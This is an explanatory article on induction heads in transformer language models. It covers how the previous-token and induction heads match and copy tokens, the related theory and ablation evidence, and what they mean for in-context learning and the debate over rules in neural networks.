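# Induction heads as content-independent copying operations in transformers

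## Transformers and the dispute about rules

An induction head is a small component that forms inside transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, and continues repeated patterns. Suppose a prompt contains the made-up words "blick dax", discusses something else for a few sentences, and then repeats "blick". A trained model will usually give "dax" a high probability as the next word. If the two words never appeared side by side in the model's training text, the link between them must come from the prompt.

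In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the pattern in general terms. After A followed by B, a later A makes B more likely, "regardless of what A and B are". To test for induction heads, they feed the model a random sequence, repeat it, and check which components attend back to the earlier copy and raise the probability of the token that came next there. Because the sequence has no meaning or grammar, a component that merely favours earlier words that would fit the sentence does not pass the test.

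Induction heads are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, on a measure where a random head would score about 0.011. But *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) ran the random-repeat test on models with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and found that ordinary models predict the repeated half less well as the distance between the two copies grows.

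Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued for decades over whether a neural network can follow a general rule. The induction head is a rare case in which they can examine the mechanism directly. Doing so requires some knowledge of the parts of a transformer.

### From text to vectors

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A real model would probably split "blick" into two or more tokens, but the example treats it as one for simplicity. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding, by looking up the token's row in a table learned during training.

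The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced induction heads, describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. Information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

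The stream can hold many pieces of information at once. Its vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Different heads can therefore use different subspaces, which are sets of directions that keep one kind of information separate from the rest. At the position of "dax", one subspace might encode that this token is "dax" and another that the previous token was "blick".

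Each layer has two parts. The attention part contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. The feedforward part (also called the MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. To show why moving information matters, Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. At best, this model can approximate how often one token follows another in the training text, so it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". But if "blick dax" appeared earlier and the current token is "blick", the model can't use the earlier "dax" to make its prediction, because nothing moves information between positions.

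### How an attention head chooses and copies

At every position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the head searches for from the current position. The keys represent what is available at the current and earlier positions, and the values contain what the head moves to the current position from those it attends to.

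The head scores each position by the dot product of query and key (multiply the matching entries, add up the results), scaled down by the square root of the vectors' length. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising the number e to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so a modest lead in score takes most of the attention. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, with i for the current position, j for the positions it can attend to and d for the length of the query and key vectors:

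- attention weight a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ query(i) · key(j) / √d ]
- head output at i = [ sum over j of a(i, j) × value(j) ] × output matrix

The head adds this output to the residual stream at position i. If nearly all the weight at the second "blick" falls on "dax", the head's output there consists almost entirely of information about "dax".

In an attention head, the queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the values and output matrix determine what information arrives and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. In an induction head, the first is the match step, which selects the position to attend to, and the second is the copy step, which raises the probability of the token found there. The match step depends on an earlier head that has recorded the preceding token at each position.

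### Predictions, loss and learning from the prompt

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have added, Ferrando and colleagues can split a logit into contributions from individual heads and measure, for example, how much a particular head added to the logit for "dax".

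Training consists of making such predictions over a huge body of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If "dax" comes next and had a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The heads form during training because they lower the loss, without anyone writing them by hand.

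In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) accept that models do a good deal of memorising and counting, but they reject this as a full account, since the training task leaves open how a model accomplishes it. On such an account, a model would be an enormous table of word counts, which stores how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". They compare this picture to the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that passes for intelligent by memorising a table of inputs and outputs. A table of counts from training has no entry for "blick dax", so it can't produce the prediction.

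The prediction is a very simple case of in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve because of material in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Researchers measure this in two ways, which can give different results. One is to put a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and test whether the model can do the next one. Olsson and colleagues mostly use the other, which tracks how the loss falls over the course of a text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. This comparison captures every benefit the model gets from context, but it doesn't show which ability produced the benefit. A head that only repeats strings could change the result without translating anything.

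### Finding out what a component does

A head can attend to "dax" without the model's answer depending on that attention. To test whether the answer depends on it, researchers interfere with the model and watch what changes.

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model then fails to do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while the models predicted synthetic sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference. This control matters because damage of any kind might hurt a model.

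Even a clean ablation supports only a limited conclusion. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that disabling the single top induction head harmed in-context copying, but disabling the feedforward block in the same layer did comparable or greater harm. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, disabling the head changed the copying score by 1.41, and disabling the block changed it by 2.16. The model needs the head, but much of the copying may depend on other components. Millière and Buckner (2024) give a general reason for caution in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*: networks spread information over many overlapping parts, so removing one part also disrupts others.

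Activation patching is a more delicate method that copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activity replaced by that component's saved activity from the France run. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" towards "Paris", that component carries information that the model uses to name the capital. The same could be done with one prompt containing "blick dax" and another containing "blick wug". If patching a head's output from the "dax" run into the "wug" run makes the model more likely to continue with "dax" than with "wug", the head was carrying the identity of the word to be copied.

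### The dispute about rules

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the Classical view of the mind, on which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. On this view, a complex thought contains simpler thoughts as parts, the way the expression "A&B" contains "A", and mental processes respond to that structure. For example, one operation takes anything of the form P&Q and yields P, however complicated P and Q are. Connectionists hold that networks of simple units joined by weighted connections are enough to explain thinking. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's deliberately crude illustration, such a network gets from A&B to A because a node labeled "A&B" excites a node labeled "A". Neither node is part of the other, and the labels don't affect how the network runs.

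Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument is based on systematicity. People who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". Symbol systems have this property by default, whereas a network might have one ability without the other. They did not deny that a network could implement a Classical system, as transistors do, and they did not require the mind to contain written-out rules.

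In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus imagines a learner who sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, and so on, with every example ending in 0. Asked what goes with 1111, people say 1111, but some networks say 1110, which fits the examples equally well. Marcus defines a rule as an operation over variables, which works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar items, so looking up an answer in a table doesn't count. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) says that the ability to attach a value to a variable has remained "a central point of contention" between the two camps.

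Large language models have not ended the argument. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that networks now show the flexible behaviour that used to count as evidence for symbols in the mind, so this behaviour is no longer evidence for the Classical side. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) that the challenge was always to explain systematicity, and that a system could behave perfectly while storing its sentences as a list. They also retested a transformer that its makers had presented as systematic, and found that it did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two traditions in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They replaced networks' internal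 representations with ones computed from an explicit pairing of items and positions, and the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. On their account, the networks' vectors contain symbolic structure that no one built into them.

Behaviour alone won't decide between these positions, which is why a mechanism as small as the induction circuit (the induction head together with the earlier head it relies on) is worth studying closely. Handling a new pair of tokens is not quite Marcus's test, because the model may have met each token millions of times, and a rule in Marcus's sense should also work for a token it has hardly met. Griffiths and colleagues call the circuit's copying "largely content-independent", and Millière and Buckner write that the subspace where it stores the preceding token operates "rather like a variable". These qualified descriptions leave three possibilities open. The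 circuit might apply a genuine rule to whatever tokens it receives. It might approximate such a rule, well for some tokens and badly for others. Or it might only look things up, in the prompt instead of a memorised table, and seem general because a prompt can contain anything.

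## How the induction circuit works

When "blick" appears for the second time, the induction head has to attend to "dax". The embedding of "dax" doesn't show that it came after "blick", so an earlier head has to add that information. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the two heads work together in a transformer with two attention layers and no feedforward layers, which is small enough that its computation can be traced from the weights.

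### Two heads in sequence

The previous-token head is in the first layer. At every position, it attends to the previous position and writes that token's identity into a subspace of the current position's residual stream. At "dax", it writes "blick" into a separate subspace from the one that holds "dax". The head does this throughout the text, whether or not anything repeats.

This head needs only positional information to attend to the previous token. Elhage and colleagues' models add a set of sine and cosine values for each position to the queries and keys. Moving one position along the text rotates these values by fixed angles, so the head's matrices can pick out the previous position by applying the matching rotation. The trained head attended mostly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back.

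The induction head is in the second layer. In the match step, the head builds its query at the second "blick" from the current-token subspace and its keys from the previous-token subspace, so the query for "blick" matches the key at "dax". In the copy step, the head reads the current-token subspace at "dax" and raises the logit for "dax".

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement key composition, because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. That output can also feed into the later head's queries (query composition) or values (value composition). The simplest induction circuit needs only key composition.

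The match step uses A, the token before "dax", and the copy step uses B, which is "dax" itself. Olsson and colleagues note that this largely decouples A from B, so the circuit needs no stored table of pairs. They add that some induction heads may still specialise in certain kinds of A or B.

### A worked example

In a toy example, the vocabulary has three tokens, K, Q and M, and the prompt is K Q M K. (K and Q do not stand for keys and queries here.) The tokens' one-hot vectors are (1, 0, 0) for K, (0, 1, 0) for Q and (0, 0, 1) for M. The residual stream has one three-dimensional subspace for the current token and another for the previous token. After the previous-token head runs, the stream at position 2 holds (0, 1, 0) in the first subspace, for Q, and (1, 0, 0) in the second, for the K before it.

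At position 4, the induction head's query is the vector for K. The head takes the dot product of this query with the previous-token vector at each position, which gives 1 where the previous token is K and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the head's weights scale up the dot product so that a match scores 5. Since e^5 is about 148.4 and e^0 is 1, softmax gives position 2 a weight of 148.4 / (148.4 + 3), or about 0.98.

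| Position | Current token | Previous token | Match score | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Q | K | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | M | Q | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | K | M | 0 | 0.007 |

In the copy step, the head uses these weights to average the current-token vectors. The result is about 0.980 for Q, 0.013 for K (positions 1 and 4 combined) and 0.007 for M. Suppose the head multiplies this by 5 and writes it to a third subspace, from which the model reads its logits. Q then has a logit of about 4.9 and the other logits are close to 0, so the model predicts Q with a probability of about 0.98.

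Swapping the letters in any way leaves the numbers unchanged, because every token has the same kind of vector and the head treats them all alike. But one-hot vectors need a dimension for every token, and a real head with 64 dimensions must represent a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so real token vectors overlap.

Softmax also weighs the match against every other position in the prompt. With one match among 1,000 positions, a match with a score of 5 would get only 13% of the attention. Getting back to 98% would take a score of about 10.8. If nothing matches, as in K Q M followed by some new token, all the scores are 0, so this toy head spreads its attention evenly and copies a blend of the whole prompt. Trained heads avoid that. When there was no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

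There may also be several matches. At the end of K Q K Q K M K, the three positions that follow an earlier K all score 5, so about two thirds of the attention goes to the two Qs and one third to M. Theorists idealise this case in different ways. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) keeps the even split in its definition of an induction head. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) counts only the most recent match, which here gives M. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build one transformer for that version and another for the most frequent continuation, which here is Q.

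### The circuit in matrix form

A head's query and key matrices always act as a pair, and so do its value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues multiply each pair into a single matrix (the raised T means that rows and columns change places):

- query-key matrix: W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K
- output-value matrix: W_OV = W_O W_V

The attention score from position i to position j is x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), where x(i) is the residual stream at position i and the division by √d is omitted. The head then adds W_OV x(j) to the residual stream at i, weighted by the attention from i to j.

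In the first layer the stream contains only token embeddings, so a score depends only on the two tokens involved and their positions. In the second layer it also contains what the first layer wrote. Let t(j) be the one-hot vector for the token at position j, and E the matrix that turns it into an embedding. If the previous-token head attends only one step back, and no other head in its layer matters, then after the first layer:

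- x(j) = E t(j) + W_OV(previous) E t(j−1)

Substituting this into the induction head's score gives four terms. Each compares either the current or the previous token at i with either the current or the previous token at j. Comparing current with current would send attention back to earlier copies of "blick" itself. The key-composition term compares the current token at i with the previous token at j:

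- match term: t(i)ᵀ M t(j−1), where M = Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous) E

M has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "blick" and column "dax" is the amount that a current "blick" adds to the score of any position just after a "dax". To match identical tokens, M needs large entries on its diagonal, where row and column are the same token, and small ones elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues write the whole term as Id ⊗ A ⊗ W. Id leaves the query side in place, A is the attention pattern that shifts the key side by one token, and W compares the two.

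The copy step has a matrix of the same size. With U for the final matrix that turns the stream into logits:

- copy matrix: C = U W_OV(induction) E

Each entry of C is the amount by which attending to one token changes the logit of another. A perfect copier would again have large entries on the diagonal and entries near zero elsewhere. In the K Q M K example, both M and C are 5 times the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. An exact copying rule for all tokens would have this form, so it is worth measuring how far a trained model's M and C depart from it.

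With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues summarise the matrices by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector of C is a combination of tokens that C maps to a multiple of itself, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying, which put them in the extreme corner of a plot of all the model's heads.

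This reasoning may be somewhat circular, since these heads were first noticed for their strong key composition. But strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, so the result does test the proposed mechanism.

Positive eigenvalues don't show that the heads copy every token. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. For example, suppose there are two tokens. Attending to the first raises its own logit by 3 and lowers the second's by 2, while attending to the second raises the first's logit by 2 and lowers its own by 1. Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 1, even though attending to the second token lowers that token's logit. Positive eigenvalues mean copying on average, which is weaker than copying "regardless of what A and B are".

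To see which heads were connected, Elhage and colleagues compared the size of the product of two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. In their corrected diagram, one previous-token head feeds the induction heads, and two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. Their original diagram showed only the previous-token head feeding the induction heads, with no other composition, but they later found a bug in the software behind it.

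### Scoring heads by what they do

This analysis is much harder in models with feedforward layers, because simple matrix products can't capture how those layers transform the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, using two scores that they average over ten sequences.

- **Prefix-matching score:** generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times and put a start token in front. For each token in a later repeat, take the attention it pays to the token that followed its earlier copies. The score is the average of these attention weights.
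- **Copying score:** run the model on 25 random tokens and convert the head's output directly into logits. Subtract the average logit and set anything negative to zero. The score is the share of the remaining increase that goes to the token the head attends to, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Their appendix describes the target of the first score as the token before the earlier copy, but under their definition it is the token after that copy. The prefix-matching score tests the match step, and the copying score tests the copy step. A head that scores high on both is an induction head. A third score, for previous-token heads, is the average attention from each token to the one before it in ordinary text.

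In small attention-only models, where researchers can compute both kinds of measure, the behavioural scores correlate well with the eigenvalue-based ones. In larger models, researchers often have to rely on the behavioural scores alone. Heads fall along a continuum, so the cutoff for counting one as an induction head is partly a matter of choice. The random sequences also leave out the most and least common tokens, so a head could score very well and still fail on the rarest tokens, which would be the hardest test of whether its rule holds for every token.

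### Why one layer is not enough

A single layer has no earlier head to add information about the previous token to the keys. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the vector at "dax" initially contains nothing about "blick", so it has nothing in common with the vector at the second "blick". A head could attend from the second "blick" to the first, but it could copy only "blick" from there.

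Elhage and colleagues found that attention heads in one-layer models learn something cruder, storing three-token associations from the training text, such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In the first example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind". Because the head handles attention and output separately, learning both phrases also makes it favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Many of these heads copied earlier tokens, but only to places where training statistics made those tokens plausible.

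Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model would have to be large to get round this. Their proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and k and wants the bit at that position. Alice can send Bob one message, without knowing his number. She has to send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would share a message and Bob would sometimes get the wrong answer.

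To turn the puzzle into a prompt, Alice puts her bits in every second position. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the prompt ends with another question mark. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the prompt is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A model that continues the pattern has to output whatever followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

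Suppose a one-layer transformer can do this. At the last position, each of its heads takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. Alice knows that the last token is a question mark, so she knows the query and can work out what her positions contribute to the average. She sends Bob the weighted sum of their values and their total weight, and he adds the contribution of his positions. With h heads, vectors of m dimensions and p bits of precision for each number, the length of her message in bits is proportional to h × m × p. Since the message can't be shorter than k bits, h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the length of the prompt.

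This argument fails with two layers because Alice can no longer work out her share alone. The first layer can copy Bob's tokens into Alice's positions, so each bit comes with a record of whether a question mark preceded it. Two layers can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. As Yang and colleagues state the one-layer result, no single-layer transformer can compute induction heads if its size stays fixed or grows more slowly than the sequence.

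The theorem can't by itself explain why one-layer models of the size Olsson and colleagues studied don't form induction heads. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this type trade size against precision, and don't show that a given number of heads will fail at every dimension and precision. Olsson and colleagues' small models have 12 heads per layer, 768 dimensions and room for 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the product of heads, dimension and precision (h × m × p) is 147,456, while the theorem requires no more than about 4,100. The theorem shows that a one-layer solution needs more heads, dimensions or precision as prompts grow, but not whether training would find such a solution at a feasible size.

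*Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model receives a list of key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys, and has to return its value. If each key sits in the same position as its value, as if a previous-token head had already copied it there, one layer with a single head and four dimensions is enough in principle. If key and value sit in neighbouring positions, such as "blick" followed by "dax", one layer can still solve the task by gathering the entire input at the last position and doing the lookup in the feedforward part, but the size it needs grows slightly faster than the vocabulary.

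They then trained one-layer models on both layouts, with 100 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000. When the key and value shared a position, models with 16 or 32 dimensions got more than 99% right. When the key and value were in neighbouring positions, accuracy stayed below 0.6%, and it reached only about 22% even with 10 pairs and 20 possible tokens. Since the layout was the main difference, the hard part for one layer seems to be getting the key and value into the same position, which is the previous-token head's job, rather than the lookup itself.

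Olsson and colleagues supplied the missing information another way, by altering the architecture so that each key is a learned blend of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier. This gives even a single layer the shifted key that an induction head needs.

How little the ordinary two-layer circuit needs is clear from Wang and colleagues' analysis. They define the target as a formula, with L for the last position and W for a matrix that compares tokens:

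- output = sum over s of x(s) × softmax over s of [ x(L)ᵀ W x(s−1) ]

A two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no feedforward parts can approximate this formula as closely as desired, with an error bound that doesn't depend on prompt length. The first head uses only position, and the second compares tokens regardless of position. Because the formula itself contains a softmax, even a close approximation can still spread its attention thinly over a long prompt.

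### Matching by position

Some models reach the same result through a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, of one they call pointer arithmetic. It depends on position information in the residual stream, which their own models lack.

In K Q M K, the first head would attend from the last K to the earlier K and copy the earlier K's position, 1, into the stream at position 4. The induction head then uses query composition, building its query from the copied position. It rotates the query one step forward to 2, attends to whatever token is there, and copies it, which gives Q as before.

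Both mechanisms would score well on prefix matching and copying, so these behavioural scores alone can't show whether a given head retrieves by content or by position. With key composition, the induction head performs a content-addressable lookup, finding its target by what came before it. In the pointer version, the earlier head does the matching and passes on the target's position, which the induction head uses to find it.

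### Matching on longer prefixes

Matching on a single token is often too crude, because a word like "the" may occur dozens of times in a prompt, followed by a different word each time. In the sequence X K Q Y K M X K, a head that matches only on K splits its attention almost equally between Q and M, at about 0.49 each. A person would choose Q, because Q followed the earlier X K.

A head can make the same choice if it also compares the tokens one place further back. Suppose each matching token adds 5 to the score. Q then scores 10, because both K and X match, while M scores 5, so Q gets about 99% of the attention. This requires a more complex circuit, since each position now has to store the two tokens before it in separate subspaces, and the query at the final K has to include the preceding X.

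Elhage and colleagues saw signs of this in some two-layer models, which developed an extra head that attends slightly further back than the previous token. The head that appeared in their corrected diagram is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and a third piece. After "The D", a head that compares pairs of tokens can match the similar pairs "Mr D" and "Mrs D" and copy the "urs" that followed them.

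Two layers can provably match on prefixes of several tokens if the first layer has enough heads, because different heads can fetch tokens from different distances. The number of heads needed is roughly proportional to the length of the prefix. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, two attention-only layers with one head each can't match on prefixes of four or more tokens. But *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers in general can represent induction heads for prefixes of any length. These results are compatible because the 2024 result covers only a restricted design.

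The circuit is harder to isolate in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex with more layers and feedforward parts, although it still retrieves tokens by matching repeated stretches of text. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, and that key composition with a previous-token head remains the basic building block. Olsson and colleagues found that most induction heads in 24- and 40-layer models are in the first half of the network, so many later layers can use or alter their output before the model makes its prediction.

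## What induction heads contribute to in-context learning

"In-context learning" can mean either learning a task from examples in the prompt or predicting later parts of a text better than earlier ones. A component can matter a lot for one and hardly at all for the other. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) recommend using "in-context learning" only for learning from examples (few-shot learning) and calling the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens the "token-loss difference".

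In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most of the token-loss difference in large models. They hypothesized that some of these heads copy more loosely, so that the current token only has to resemble an earlier one and the prediction only has to resemble what came next. If a prompt contains a French sentence followed by part of its English translation, such a head could find the French counterpart of the current English word and predict the English equivalent of the word after it. The proposal could therefore be true even if literal copying contributes fairly little.

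### Evidence from small and large models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and a full-scale series with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. All their causal evidence comes from the small models.

| Evidence | Type | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the token-loss difference rise together in training | Correlational | Yes, with 200 snapshots per model | Yes, with 14 or 15 snapshots per model |
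| A changed architecture shifts the rise | Causal | Yes, with one and two layers | Not tested |
| Ablation lowers the token-loss difference | Causal | Strong without feedforward layers, weaker with them | Not tested |
| Induction heads also do harder tasks | Examples | None given | A few heads in the largest model |

Induction heads form during a short phase change early in training. In the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rises from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stays. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th, on geometric average. The model improves mostly on repeated text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, it gets better at completing "Dursleys". It gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs",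 which is the mistake a copying head would cause.

Still, something else could cause both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that lower the loss. To test the connection, they used the altered architecture that blends each key with the one before it. One-layer models then showed the rise, which they otherwise lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This makes a coincidence unlikely, but in larger models other mechanisms could still contribute as much as induction heads.

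The strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablations by Olsson and colleagues. In small attention-only models, they found that induction heads produced almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Removing most other heads increased this difference. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the prompt, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the prompt to improve. A model can therefore get worse overall and still score higher on this measure. In models with feedforward layers, they considered the ablations only suggestive, since attention and feedforward layers may produce the difference together.

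"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of what individual heads do in large models. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the paper's test for induction heads also helped translate between English, French and German, and another matched more abstract patterns. But the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally. Such heads make it more plausible that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but they weaken the connection between that hypothesis and literal copying.

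Olsson and colleagues also found that the token-loss difference is about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large models gained all of their advantage very early in the text, mostly within the first ten tokens. Since large models are usually far better at learning from examples, the token-loss difference is probably a poor measure of that ability.

### Heads that carry the task

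Learning from examples seems to depend more on another group of heads than on induction heads. Given a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", these heads produce outputs that represent the task, here naming a country's capital. The sum of the heads' average outputs on such prompts is called a function vector. When researchers add this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway.

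Yin and Steinhardt compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with ten examples of a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with this average. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's function vector score.

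In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both the function vector score and the induction score. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so an ablation that targets one group can easily damage the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without regard to this overlap, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads.

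They then repeated the ablations while protecting the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm on 19 test tasks as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while protecting the top induction heads still did serious harm. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two groups mattered about equally, which may be one reason studies of small models gave induction heads a larger role.

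This control may not fully separate the two mechanisms, because a head just outside the top 2% for induction may still do a fair amount of matching and copying. Yin and Steinhardt consider the possibility that function vector heads combine induction with something else, and they found that many of these heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training. The result is strong evidence against the idea that large models learn from examples mainly through dedicated copying heads, but weaker evidence against the idea that function vector heads do some matching and copying themselves.

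The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads lowered this difference more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same split in new models with up to 3 billion parameters.

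They also measured the damage at each position in the text. The harm from removing function vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing, as one would expect if a longer text offers more to copy. The token-loss difference subtracts the loss at one position from the loss at another, so an ablation that raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token leaves the difference unchanged. In their standard 3-billion-parameter model, removing 9% of heads harmed predictions of late tokens more when those were function vector heads, even though removing induction heads lowered the difference more. Induction heads can therefore explain much of the improvement over the course of a text without being the most important heads for predicting its later parts.

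How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it is built. Kapl and colleagues trained one model that started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and another that ran the same block of layers twice. Ablating many induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in both of these models than in a standard model, though function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks in all three.

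### Training without a reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model needs induction heads to develop its other abilities, which ablating a finished model can't show. Its method, HAPAX, changes training by leaving a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already appeared as a pair in the text. In "blick dax … blick dax", the second "dax" stays in the input, but predicting it well doesn't lower the loss. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

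One experiment compared two billion-parameter models, one trained with HAPAX and one trained in the ordinary way. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. At an earlier point in training, the ordinary model got 93.7% of these repeats right and the HAPAX model got 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of excluded tokens chosen at random, got 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from didn't cause the drop in copying. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

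Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 few-shot tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming a capital or translating a word. Accuracy averaged 19.5% for the HAPAX model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. The models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. It did worse on nearly all the tasks that required copying an answer from the prompt.

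Some of the 34 tasks have few possible answers, so a model can often find the correct one by copying from the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed every example with the correct answer, the HAPAX model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The HAPAX model scored higher on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant. But this version puts a copying model at a disadvantage, since any answer it copies from the examples is now wrong. It may also favour the HAPAX model, whose training rewards it for not repeating itself. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, while the HAPAX model rose from 9.4% to 18.1%. Because the two versions of the test are biased in opposite directions, they support the claim that few-shot learning can develop with much less copying, but not the claim that suppressing copying improves it.

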